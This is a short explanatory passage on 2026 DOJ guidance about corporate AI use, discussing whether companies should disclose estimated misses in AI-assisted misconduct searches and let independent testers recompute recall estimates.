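The DOJ guidance doesn't require companies to measure recall. It creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular testing method or way of keeping records (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It may still encourage companies to search properly, because prosecutors may credit a program that takes AI risks seriously even if it fails to prevent misconduct. Detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it can also count strongly in a company's favor.

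A company's lawyers may still worry that admitting to 980 probable misses will help a prosecutor. They can take some reassurance from the memo, because weak controls alone don't establish criminal intent under most laws. But Robinson notes that the department can also use civil law, including the False Claims Act, and can revise the guidance. Falsely claiming that the search was complete seems riskier than admitting the misses, particularly if the company's own sample contradicts the claim.

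In a statement released with the Department of Justice's memo (2026), Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the department's AI task force, urged companies to "welcome independent testing". A developer could do this by giving its tester the list of runs, the discard set and the labeled sample, so that the tester can recalculate the recall estimate.
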